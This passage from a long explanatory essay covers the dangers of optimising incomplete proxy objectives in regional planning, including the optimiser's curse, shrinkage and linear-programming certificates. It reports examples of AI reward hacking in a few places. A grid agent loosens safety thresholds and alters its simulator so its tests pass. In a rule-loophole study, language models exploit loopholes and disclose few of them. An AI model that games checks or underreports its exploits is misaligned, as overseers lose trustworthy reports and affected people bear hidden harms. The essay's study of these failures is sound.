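Theorem 1 does not by itself prove harm, because some things may deserve to be at their floor. A plan that abolishes a useless form, for example, hurts nobody. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy is bound to do harm, which is *compactness*. The condition holds if, for any level of value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. In plain terms, whichever way one keeps changing the world, one eventually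 runs out of resources or drops below the chosen level.

When the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will push true value down to any given level, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. When it fails, some incomplete proxy can avoid this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition roughly requires diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses.

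*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with a small economy that has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Its true value is *x* + *y*, and its resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the optimiser stops at a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total falls to −5.68. The optimiser has given up ten units of beauty to gain 0.07 of happiness, and it would give up even more if beauty could fall further.

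Neth also gives a case without compactness, where the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Giving up a unit of *x* always allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, however low *x* already is. Optimising the proxy therefore does no harm, even though it ignores *x*.

Neth has two objections to basing the argument on compactness, and the 100-attribute economy illustrates the first. Suppose the region is poorly run and starts with every attribute at 0.4, which uses only 16 of its 100 units of resources and gives a true value of 40. The optimiser takes the same proxy to the same end point as before, with the counted attributes at 2 and the rest at 0. True value rises to 50, so people are better off. Compactness holds here, as it did for the region that started at 1, but this time the floor stopped the losses before they outweighed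 the gains. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough.

The second objection is that compactness excludes reasonable accounts of value. People can surely be harmed even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But if there is such a limit, every state is worth at least that much, so for any level below the limit the set contains every state the resources allow. That set extends downwards without end, so it is not compact.

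Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one uncounted attribute is above its floor. In the example, the best state has every attribute at 1, so the condition holds whether the region starts at 100 or at 40. Optimising the proxy therefore leads to a state worse than the best, here 50 instead of 100. *Actual Balance* holds if some uncounted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. With one attribute at its floor of 0 and the other 99 sharing all the resources equally, the most the region can reach is √9,900, or about 99.5. A region at 100 therefore meets the condition and is sure to end up worse off, while a region at 40 does not meet it.

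Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. A region that starts with every attribute at 0.9 is worth 90 and fails the test, because 99.5 is more than 90, but optimising the proxy would still reduce its value to 50. In this example, optimising the proxy makes the region worse off whenever the present is worth more than 50. The reviewer should therefore ask whether people would swap today's region for one with the highest possible income and everything uncounted at its worst. In most places they would not, and the reviewer can judge this without exact numbers. Neth gives a similar reason for expecting the present to be fairly balanced, and refers to Chesterton's fence, the advice to leave a fence standing until one knows why somebody built it.

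The same figures can be used to work out the value of better measurement. Neth calls the gap between the best state and the proxy's end point the *ideal proxy loss*, and it is 50 from either start. Finding out about the other 75 attributes and adding them to the objective is worthwhile if the resources needed are worth less than 50 on the same scale, even for the region that the proxy would have improved.

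All these results describe where the optimisation ends. They don't show how soon problems start, so a government that stops optimising early may never encounter them.

### Changing the goal along the way

The poorly run region gains a great deal before it loses anything. Suppose the uncounted attributes stay at 0.4 while the optimiser spends the idle resources on the 25 it counts. Those 25 rise to 1.88 each, and true value reaches 77. After that, further gains in the score come at the expense of the other attributes, and true value falls from 77 to 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system leaves every uncounted attribute unchanged and the proxy weighs the counted ones correctly, any gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. They add that this is hard to arrange, because the system would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

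Another remedy is to revise the objective as the optimisation proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider the worst case, in which the system might wreck an attribute that the score leaves out for a tiny gain in the score, so the only safe instruction is to switch off at once. To get a more useful result, they then assume that the system lowers the omitted attributes only when this allows gains in the counted ones.

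Their method depends on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the extra value from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra resources that requires. In the 100-attribute economy, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*), so the most neglected attributes have the highest. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough step is certain to raise true value. The government can then measure again, choose a new proxy and take another step.

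Combining the two remedies works even better. In each round, the proxy counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others alone. If one attribute is at 1.6 and the other at 0.2, their sum is 1.8, but the same resources could hold both at 1.14, for a sum of 2.28. Repeating such trades leads to the best possible state.

Neth thinks this method is too demanding. Governments use proxies because they cannot measure everything, and the method requires them to measure every attribute and its sensitivity in every state. Neth suggests a more modest approach called "chill optimization", which means using the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. It requires only a sense of whether life is improving. Neth concedes that even this can be hard to judge, because effects may appear late and changes may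 have other causes. For instance, a recession in the third year of the region's plan would make it harder to tell whether the plan was working.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

An objective can cover everything that matters and still be wrong if it gives the items the wrong weights. Neth mentions this as one of two further kinds of proxy. The other measures something that merely tends to accompany what people want. Average income is partly a proxy of this second kind, since richer places tend to be healthier, but a plan that cuts clinic hours can raise income without improving health.

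Officials have to guess the weights, but small errors do little damage in the 100-attribute economy. Suppose the score includes all 100 attributes but gives 25 of them double weight. The optimiser sets those 25 at 1.51 and the rest at 0.76, and true value falls from 100 to 94. With triple weight it falls to 87, and with tenfold weight to 64.

The worst case is much lower. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from true value only in how they trade attributes off against each other. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes have limited ranges, such a proxy can lead to a given low true value if and only if some efficient state has a true value that low. Putting all the region's resources into a single attribute is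 efficient. That attribute reaches 10, the other 99 are at 0, and true value is 10 out of a possible 100. So some proxy that rewards all 100 attributes still leads to a true value of only 10.

Their example is a restaurant run by a software agent with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and a goal that includes both. Some ways of weighting the two lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice customer satisfaction entirely.

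Cross and colleagues also prove that an objective can nearly always agree closely with people's own judgement when tested before use, and still lead to the worst possible state. This holds however strict the test is. One such objective takes people's true values and adds a very thin spike that gives the worst state the top score. The spike is too narrow for a random test to find, but the optimiser finds it because it searches for the highest score.

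If an objective badly misjudges one plan in a million, a reviewer who checks it on 1,000 random plans has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. If the misjudged plan has the highest score, the system will recommend it every time. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist, and they call this one "not particularly natural". Still, people should judge the recommended plan itself and plans close to it, because doing so takes little effort and agreement on random plans is weak evidence about an extreme one.

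### How much an objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's wishes an objective must carry before a very capable system can safely pursue it. They measure the information in bits, or yes-or-no answers, and obtain a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to pick out a long list of about 1 ÷ *p* good ones for at least one to be within reach. *D* increases as the lowest acceptable value rises further above the value the system would achieve by pursuing a meaningless goal.

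Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and a meaningless goal yields 0.01. Then *D* is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99), or about 2.3 bits. The region's objective is a single line, but if *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is about 100 pages of plain text. If *p* is one in a billion, it needs about 100,000 pages.

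These figures do not apply to the region. The bound assumes that the designer cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of another, but a person who minds missed appointments in one village will also mind them in the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the number of pages would still be enormous. Their system also has thorough information about its environment and can take almost any action, whereas the region's optimiser can only set 100 levers within legal limits.

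In their example of a failure, an electricity company has a software agent manage its grid and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but, as Marklund and colleagues say, they could not list all such tricks in advance. Dantzig likewise did not foresee that his diet program would recommend bran and molasses.

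The paper's more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", is that even an objective with very little information can improve on the present if the system pursues it with limited force, staying close to ordinary behaviour. The poorly run region showed the same pattern when its true value peaked at 77 before falling to 50. This is one reason to limit how far a plan may move from today's settings.

### Loopholes in written rules

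A constraint is a written rule, and people have long found ways to obey rules while defeating their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether AI systems do this without being asked. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed a known loophole. Another 20 have invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those rules into fictional worlds. A language model proposed strategies, a second model simulated the results, and the first learned by trial and error to score higher. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers' program added a rule against it.

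On the historical rules, the model's strategies covered 61.25% of the amendments that had closed real loopholes, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of those amendments. In one case, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's contract. Its plan was to book a longer trip and leave at the stopover, carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase would travel on, and keep the booking separate from any frequent flyer account. The plan conflicted with nine of the ten amendments that airlines later made.

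Training was not the main source of these discoveries, since the same number of answers from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the amendments. Some of the loopholes are well known, and the model may have read about them. But the trained model also found 52% of the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds, which it could not have read about. Another limitation is that a language model both simulated the consequences and judged the matches, although the judge agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 cases.

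Two findings are relevant to how a government should write constraints. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found in total. Many of the new rules also fixed only the wording, so later strategies exploited the same underlying weakness in more compliant language. A limit on bouillon cubes likewise leaves the underlying weakness in place.

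A system may not point out the loopholes it uses. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It did well when a strategy involved explicitly legal or ethical language, and badly when the loophole lay in an unclear procedure or in the way two institutions interacted. Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for ways around a rule, but almost never when the researchers presented the same task as a request for a high score.

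Liu and colleagues suggest running the method on a proposed rule before it takes effect and having experts check what it finds. The region could do this with its objective and constraints. The second team, which argues for rejecting the plan, could ask another model for plans that score well but that residents would hate, and then see which constraints, if any, rule them out.

### Making the list

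The region's objective is average household income after tax in the fifth year, and each part of that phrase leaves something out. An average doesn't show who gains. If the richest tenth of households gained €15,000 each and the other nine-tenths lost €333 each, the average would still rise by the promised €1,200 (1,500 − 300). Measuring only the fifth year leaves out the sixth, when the unrepaired roads start to fall apart. Measuring only income leaves out most of the other things that matter to households.

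| What people care about | Where it appears | What the plan could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Average income in year five | Objective | Raise it by 4% |
| A balanced budget | Constraint | Nothing, the limit protects it |
| Incomes of poorer households | Neither | Lower them while the average rises |
| Income after year five | Neither | Lower it by putting off repairs |
| Hospital appointments | Neither | Cause 6,000 missed visits a year |
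| The ferry | Neither | Close it |

Each item marked "neither" can be given a weight in the objective or a minimum level as a constraint. By Theorem 1, the optimiser tends to drive uncounted attributes to their floors, so raising those floors can greatly reduce the harm. In the 100-attribute economy, suppose every attribute starts at 1 and the government requires each uncounted attribute to stay at 0.8 or above. The optimiser then ends at a true value of 96 instead of 50. If the government thinks of only 50 of the 75 uncounted attributes, the true value is 81, and the 25 it forgot still fall to zero.

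Omissions are the hard part, and professional optimisation modellers expect to make some. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 modellers for *It Was a Magical Box*, from fields including logistics, healthcare, defence and education. One said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. Customers' first descriptions tend to be vague and sometimes contradict themselves, and the knowledge needed is spread across several people.

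These developers rely more on showing people a candidate solution than on asking for a complete list. One who worked in education found this the best way to get people to look critically at it and ask whether it would work for them. It helps to present the solution in a familiar form, such as a sample timetable for a school administrator or a technical drawing for an engineer. Developers also do "sniff tests", reading the output for anything that defies common sense, and try small cases where a mistake is easy to see.

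One developer starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time, checking at each step that the solution changes as expected. This would suit the region well because large omissions would be easy to spot. With only a budget limit, for example, the system might recommend closing every clinic and tripling every fee. Officials could then add a minimum level of service, run the system again and see what the new plan sacrifices.

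The 15 interviewees were a small sample, all from the United States, and six were doctoral students. Their customers were usually in the room and could complain, unlike most of the people a regional plan affects. One developer described how hard it can be to reach people with hands-on knowledge. A receptionist at a village clinic may be the first to see the problem with the appointments, if somebody shows them the new bus timetable, the clinic hours and the hospital's parking charge together.

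## Checking whether the promised gain is real

Even if the receptionist and others have pointed out the omissions and the objective now includes everything people care about, the plan may bring less than the predicted €1,200 per household. Predicted scores contain errors, and a search for the highest one tends to pick a plan whose score is too high.

### Why the winner disappoints

In a simple example, a world model scores ten plans that would all change nothing. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With 100 such plans the highest averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. Searching more plans therefore raises the predicted gain of the top-scoring plan, even though none of the plans would change anything.

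James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Their argument assumes only that each plan's estimate is right on average. The estimate for the truly best plan then averages that plan's true value. The winning estimate can't be lower than that one, and the winner's true value can't be higher than the best plan's. Therefore

average promise ≥ true value of the best plan ≥ average result.

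All three are equal only if the errors never change which plan ranks first. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting, where a model fits its training data better than new data.

The curse is weaker when one option stands out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, calculate the expected disappointment when choosing among three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when the true values of neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and 0.07 when they differ by three. Their original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. An optimiser that compares many slight variations on one plan is closer to the first case, since most of its options are almost equally good.

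*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published on the problem in 2007, stresses that the curse makes the forecast too high but does not necessarily make the choice bad. The highest-scoring plan may still be the best option, but a reviewer needs a correct forecast to decide whether it is worth its cost.

### A hundred small errors

A simplified version of the region shows how the errors add up. It has 94,000 households and 100 levers. Each lever can be set to +1 or −1, with today's setting in between. At +1 a lever adds its effect to the region's total yearly income, and at −1 it subtracts the same amount. The levers do not interact. The world model estimates each effect with an independent error whose standard deviation is €1m. The optimiser chooses +1 when the estimate is positive and −1 when it is negative, so each lever adds the absolute value of its estimated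 effect to the score.

Suppose first that no lever has any effect. Each estimate is then pure error, with an average size of √(2/π), or 0.80. The predicted gain from all 100 levers is therefore about €80m, but the actual gain is zero on average.

Now suppose that the true effects also have a standard deviation of €1m, centred on zero. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about €1.41m, so the promised gain is 100 × 0.80 × €1.41m, or about €113m. This is equivalent to the recommendation's figure of €1,200 for each of the 94,000 households. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real effects and half from error, so on average the real effect is half the estimate. The real gain is therefore about €56m, or €600 per household.

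| Levers | Promise if no lever matters | Promise if levers matter | Result if levers matter | Excess promised | Standard error of a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 19.9 | 28.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 79.8 | 112.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 10.0 |

(All amounts are in millions of euros. The excess is the promise minus the result when levers matter.)

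The last column shows why an ordinary margin of error does not reveal the excess. If officials had fixed the plan before anyone estimated the effects, the 100 errors would partly cancel and the total would have a standard error of €10m. An analyst who overlooked that the system chose the plan using these estimates might therefore report a gain of €113m, give or take €20m, when the likely result is €56m. The excess grows in proportion to the number of levers, while the standard error grows only with the square root of that number. The excess is therefore easy to ignore with one lever, but with 100 it is more than five times the standard error.

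### Shrinking the promise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is a judgement, made before seeing the estimate, of how large such effects usually are. If the true effects are centred on zero and follow a bell curve, as the errors do, Bayes' rule gives

corrected effect = estimate × T² ÷ (T² + E²),

where T is the standard deviation of the true effects and E is that of the errors. In the region both are 1, so an estimate of €2m becomes €1m. If E were 2, only a fifth of the estimate would remain. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

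Shrinkage lowers the promised gain without changing the plan when all the estimates are equally reliable, but it can change which option is chosen when some are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label, which reads 50. The labels on nine others may be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60, but all nine boxes contain 45. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, while someone who shrinks the nine unreliable labels towards their average takes the box with 50.

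The choice of prior matters, because one that is too generous leaves the promised gain inflated and one that is too harsh can lead you to reject a good plan. With 100 levers, you can set the prior partly from the estimates themselves, since their variance should be about T² + E². If E is 1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, then T is 1. If the estimates vary no more than their errors, there is probably no real gain to find. A hundred estimates give the standard deviation to within about 7%, which is enough to tell these cases apart. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to experiments at Meta, and shrinks each result by an amount that depends on that experiment.

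The correction depends on an accurate figure for E. If analysts believe the errors are half their actual size, they will attribute too much of the spread to real effects and shrink the €113m to €99m instead of €56m.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. Uncorrected estimates can work well for choosing among options. But if the plan costs €70m a year to run, a decision-maker would adopt it based on the uncorrected estimate and reject it based on the corrected one.

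### Far from anything tried before

So far we have assumed that the errors are the same size everywhere. In practice they grow as a plan moves away from past settings, because the world model has to *extrapolate*, or predict beyond its data. Suppose +1 and −1 are the ends of each lever's legal range, and officials have usually moved levers only about a tenth of the way. A typical past plan is then √(100 × 0.1²), or one unit, from the usual settings. The recommended plan, which moves all 100 levers to the ends of their ranges, is ten units away. If the records give the effect of a tenth of the full move to within €0.1m, extending a straight line to the full move increases the error to €1m. The error could be larger if the effect doesn't follow a straight line.

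Average accuracy doesn't protect against this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove it in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a simple case that fits the region's ferry. Suppose revenue rises steadily with the fare until the fare reaches 99% of the legal maximum, peaks there at 100, then falls to zero at the maximum because passengers stop taking the ferry. Analysts have data from every part of the range and fit a straight line, which is typically wrong by only about 6. The optimiser picks the maximum fare, where the line predicts revenue of 99.5 but the true revenue is zero. More data would not help, because a straight line cannot rise and then fall.

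In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) describe the usual practice as learning a model from data and then optimising it as if it were exact. They note that this is especially risky for social systems, where outside influences missing from the model can change the result.

### Optimising from records alone

Engineers have the same problem when tests are expensive or dangerous, as with aircraft and proteins. *Offline model-based optimisation* means looking for a better design using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured results. The simplest method is to train a neural network to predict results, then repeatedly adjust a design in whatever direction raises the prediction.

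Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, found that the simple method can propose designs worse than the best one already known. One task was to design a simulated robot's body, described by 60 variables, using data on about 25,000 past designs. The best past design scored 0.565, but the best one the simple method proposed scored only 0.293.

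They instead trained the network to underestimate designs that an optimiser would move towards. During training, the program starts from past designs and takes 50 steps in the direction of higher predictions, as the optimiser will do later. It then trains the network to give lower scores to the designs it reaches and higher scores to the past ones, while still fitting the measured results. A weight sets the strength of this penalty, and it has to be large enough to remove false peaks but small enough to let the optimiser leave the past designs.

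Conservative models produced better designs than the best past one on all seven tasks, including one with 5,126 dimensions. But the researchers let each method propose 128 designs, measured them all and counted only the best, whereas a government gets to try one. The simple method also did as well as any other on superconducting materials, so false peaks don't spoil the results on every problem.

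Conservative models are now one of the standard methods that newer ones are compared against. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares them with methods that rank designs instead of predicting their scores, and with methods that pull proposals back towards past data. Overrated solutions are still a problem. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) reports that two methods built for searches where new designs can be tested often produce overrated and even invalid solutions when they have only old data.

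*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some functions are easy to predict almost everywhere and easy to optimise once known, but impossible to optimise well from any reasonable number of past examples. These include some smooth-sided, bowl-shaped functions with a single lowest value. When such a function's values range from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a result much closer to the minimum than 0.5, because the location of the minimum depends on details that hardly ever affect the examples.

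Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of problem, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes. Nobody can confirm this accuracy from old records alone, but a reviewer can ask to see the path and find where it leaves the data. Qian and colleagues' method, which builds on this idea, had the best average rank among 25 methods on five benchmark tasks. Its average rank was 3.1, so other methods often beat it, and a reviewer can't treat the choice of method as a guarantee.

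### Scoring the plan with fresh data

A new estimate can reveal the optimiser's curse if its errors are unrelated to the errors that influenced the choice. Suppose another team estimates the 100 effects again from new data, with independent errors of the same size. Their estimate of the recommended plan's gain is €56m on average, with a standard error of €10m. If no lever has any effect, their estimate is about zero instead of the promised €80m.

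Published research rarely includes such a test. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53, the researchers scored the decision with the same kind of model that chose it, and in 35 it was exactly the same model. They most often defended this by saying that the model predicted accurately.

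Bastani and colleagues tested how misleading this can be by simulating the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the place, but not on the combination, so no way of matching people to places could raise total employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used an optimiser to place 1,000 more. The established scoring method gave a gain of around 60%.

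Even a second model trained on separate data can repeat the mistake. Suppose education helps refugees find work equally everywhere, but nearly all past refugees went to city B. The data cannot show whether education helps in general or only in B. Many statistical methods avoid extreme estimates to keep their results stable, and here such a method attributes half of education's effect to each explanation. The optimiser then sends educated refugees to B and the others to city A, and the model predicts a gain that doesn't exist. If one standard deviation more education raises the chance of employment by ten percentage points, the false gain is about two points. A second model of the same type divides the effect in the same way, so it appears to confirm the gain.

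Analysts can avoid models altogether by using *inverse probability weighting*. They look only at past cases where the actual decision happened to match the recommended one, and give more weight to cases where a match was unlikely. The method is unbiased if past decisions were random with known probabilities, but it uses very little of the data. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to their recommended location.

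Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who did the original refugee-matching work, answered this criticism in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by scoring their real American plan again. The model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points in employment, and inverse probability weighting gave 14.2. The researchers found no sign of the curse and suggested that their models had already shrunk the extreme predictions. But the 95% interval for the weighting estimate ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so a much smaller gain is also possible. With updated data, the model predicted 8.4 points and weighting gave 4.3, again with a wide interval.

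A Swiss field trial allows a more direct comparison of predicted and measured gains. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that employment after three years rose by 4.6 percentage points, whereas an early calculation from past data had predicted 11. Much of the difference may come from the trial's tighter quotas and sparser data. For the matching policy that officials actually used, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points for refugees placed after the pandemic, and the trial measured 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial detected none. A model that predicts well in ordinary conditions can therefore fail when conditions change.

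### Checking the region's plan

No past year had all 100 levers at their recommended settings, so the region cannot use inverse probability weighting on the whole plan. It can instead set aside half its records before the search begins, but halving the data raises the standard deviation of each error from €1m to €1.41m. The optimiser now predicts a gain of €138m, because it favours overestimated settings and larger errors mean larger overestimates. Its plan delivers only €46m. When the region tests the plan on the other half of the records, it estimates a gain of about €46m, with a standard error of €14m. A predicted gain that falls by two-thirds on fresh data is a clear warning. So is an optimiser's score that keeps rising during the search while the score on fresh data levels off or falls.

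Since models of the same type can share a bias, the second score should also come from a different kind of model, preferably one economists built from other regions' records. If the two models give similar scores for past years but different scores for the plan, the difference probably comes from extrapolation.

The next step is to measure how far the plan is from past settings. Checking one lever at a time can miss a new combination. Suppose the property tax and the building fee have each varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 but have nearly always moved together, with a correlation of 0.95. A plan that raises one by 0.1 and cuts the other by 0.1 keeps both within their normal range, but puts the gap between them more than six standard deviations from its usual value. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes such correlations into account, so it would show that the plan is unusual.

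The reviewer can then shrink the estimated effects and compare the plan with one that moves every lever in the same direction but less far. Suppose that moving the levers also causes a loss that the world model doesn't include, equal to €60m × s², where s is the share of the full move. At a tenth of the full move, the loss is €0.6m, which is less than the €1m standard error for a plan that size, so past records could easily fail to show it.

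| Share of the full move | Promise | Promise after shrinking | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €11m | €6m | €5m |
| 0.5 | €56m | €28m | €13m |
| 1 | €113m | €56m | −€4m |

Shrinkage corrects for the random errors but not for the missing loss, so the full plan still looks twice as good as the half-way plan, although it is actually worse than doing nothing. The reviewer doesn't have the last column in advance, but can see that the second half of the move accounts for half the promised gain and takes the region five units further from anything in its records. Unless a different kind of model also predicts a gain from the second half, the half-way plan is safer, and its results will give the region data from much closer to the full plan.

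## Asking why this plan was chosen

A reviewer who has confirmed a plan's gain on fresh data still has to tell the council why the system chose that plan over the alternatives. If the objective and the constraints are known equations, the reviewer can find the answer in them. The clearest case is a *linear program*, in which the objective and every constraint add up lever settings, each multiplied by a fixed number. Dantzig's diet problems were linear programs.

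### Two programmes and three limits

Suppose the region has to divide some money between training and roads. It will spend €*x* million on training and €*y* million on roads. The world model predicts that each million spent on training adds €3m a year to residents' incomes and each million spent on roads adds €2m. There are three limits:

- The budget is €4m, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4.
- The region has nine planners. Each million of training keeps one of them busy and each million of roads keeps three busy, so *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9.
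- The local colleges have room for only €3m of training, so *x* ≤ 3.

Neither amount can be negative. The optimiser maximises 3*x* + 2*y* and recommends (3, 1), which means €3m for training and €1m for roads. This plan adds €11m a year.

On a chart, the allowed plans fill a shape with five corners, and at least one best plan is always at a corner. Corner (0, 0) scores 0, (3, 0) scores 9, (3, 1) scores 11, (1.5, 2.5) scores 9.5 and (0, 3) scores 6. The reviewer can check all five by hand. But if 100 levers each have only a lowest and a highest setting, there are about 10³⁰ corners, so the reviewer needs a proof that doesn't require checking every corner.

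### Prices that prove the answer

Such a proof exists, and for this problem it takes one line. Multiply the budget limit by two and add the college limit:

2 × (*x* + *y*) + 1 × *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 3.

The left side is 3*x* + 2*y*, which is the score, and the right side is 11. No plan within the limits can score more than 11, and (3, 1) scores exactly that.

The multipliers in the proof are 2 for the budget, 0 for the planners and 1 for the colleges. Each is also a *shadow price*, the amount the best score would rise if the region loosened that limit by one unit. Because the colleges are full, another €1m of budget would go to roads and add €2m. Room for another €1m of training would let the region move €1m from roads to training, for a gain of 3 − 2 = €1m. Another planner would add nothing, because the plan uses only six of the nine.

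Any set of prices gives a ceiling on the score if it passes two tests. No price may be negative, and for each lever, the limits that one unit uses must be worth at least as much, at these prices, as the unit adds to the score. A million of training uses one unit of each limit, worth 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. A million of roads uses one unit of budget and three planners, worth 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, so both levers pass. The ceiling is the total of each price multiplied by its limit, here 2 × 4 + 0 × 9 + 1 × 3 = 11. The *strong duality* theorem guarantees that whenever a linear program has a best plan, some such set of prices gives a ceiling equal to the best score.

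The plan and its prices together form a certificate that you can check in a spreadsheet. For 100 levers and 30 limits, the check takes 100 sums for the levers, 30 to confirm that the plan respects the limits, and a comparison of two totals.

### How far the answer holds

Each price applies only over a certain range. If the budget rises from €4m to €5m, the extra million goes to roads and all nine planners are then busy, so a sixth million would add nothing. A council that multiplied the price by an extra €3m would expect €6m more income but get only €2m.

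| Limit | Now | Used by the plan | Shadow price | Price holds while the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (€m) | 4 | 4 | 2 | from 3 to 5 |
| Planners | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 or more |
| College places (€m) | 3 | 3 | 1 | from 1.5 to 4 |

The predicted returns have ranges too. If the return on training stays at 3, the return on roads must rise from 2 to above 3 before the plan changes. At 3.1, the best plan is to spend €1.5m on training and €2.5m on roads. This gives the roads department a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a change to the problem that would have led to a different answer: "If a million spent on roads brought in more than €3m a year, you would get €2.5m instead of €1m." The department can then look for evidence that the estimate of €2m is at least a third too low.

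These ranges assume that only one number changes at a time. If training were worth 2.4 and roads 2.6, each figure would be within its own range, but the plan would no longer be best. The plan fills the colleges first and gives roads what is left, so it stays best as long as training is worth at least as much per euro as roads. If both estimates could be wrong by the same percentage, the plan would still be best with errors of up to 20%, when both could be worth 2.4.

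Reviewers can confirm a shadow price by changing the limit and solving again. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a software library that automates this for several solvers, the programs that carry out the search. In one example, a factory makes chairs and tables, and the shadow price of material is 6.67. Solving again with 20 fewer units of material gives a profit that is 133.33 lower, which is 20 times the shadow price. On a modest computer, the library took 1.7 milliseconds for each such question about a linear program with 160 variables and 200 constraints, so a reviewer could try a thousand limits in about two seconds.

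### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate proves that (3, 1) is best for the problem as written, so it doesn't account for anything the problem leaves out. If spending more than €0.5m on roads meant closing the only bus route to the hospital for a year, the prices 2, 0 and 1 would still prove that no plan beats 11, because bus routes are not in the equations.

If somebody notices this and adds the constraint *y* ≤ 0.5, the best plan becomes (3, 0.5), worth 10. A new certificate proves this, with a price of 3 on the college limit and 2 on the new road limit, since 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 10. Both plans now have valid certificates, and the council has to decide which problem it meant to solve. The calculation helps by showing that keeping the bus route open costs €1m a year in income.

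The certificate also takes the predicted returns of 3 and 2 as given, so if the optimiser's curse has inflated them, the 11 is inflated too.

### What the losing side wants to know

People who lose out usually want to know what it would have taken for them to win. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) defines three versions of this question, and the roads department can ask all of them. For example, it could ask how valuable its projects would have to be for it to get at least €2m.

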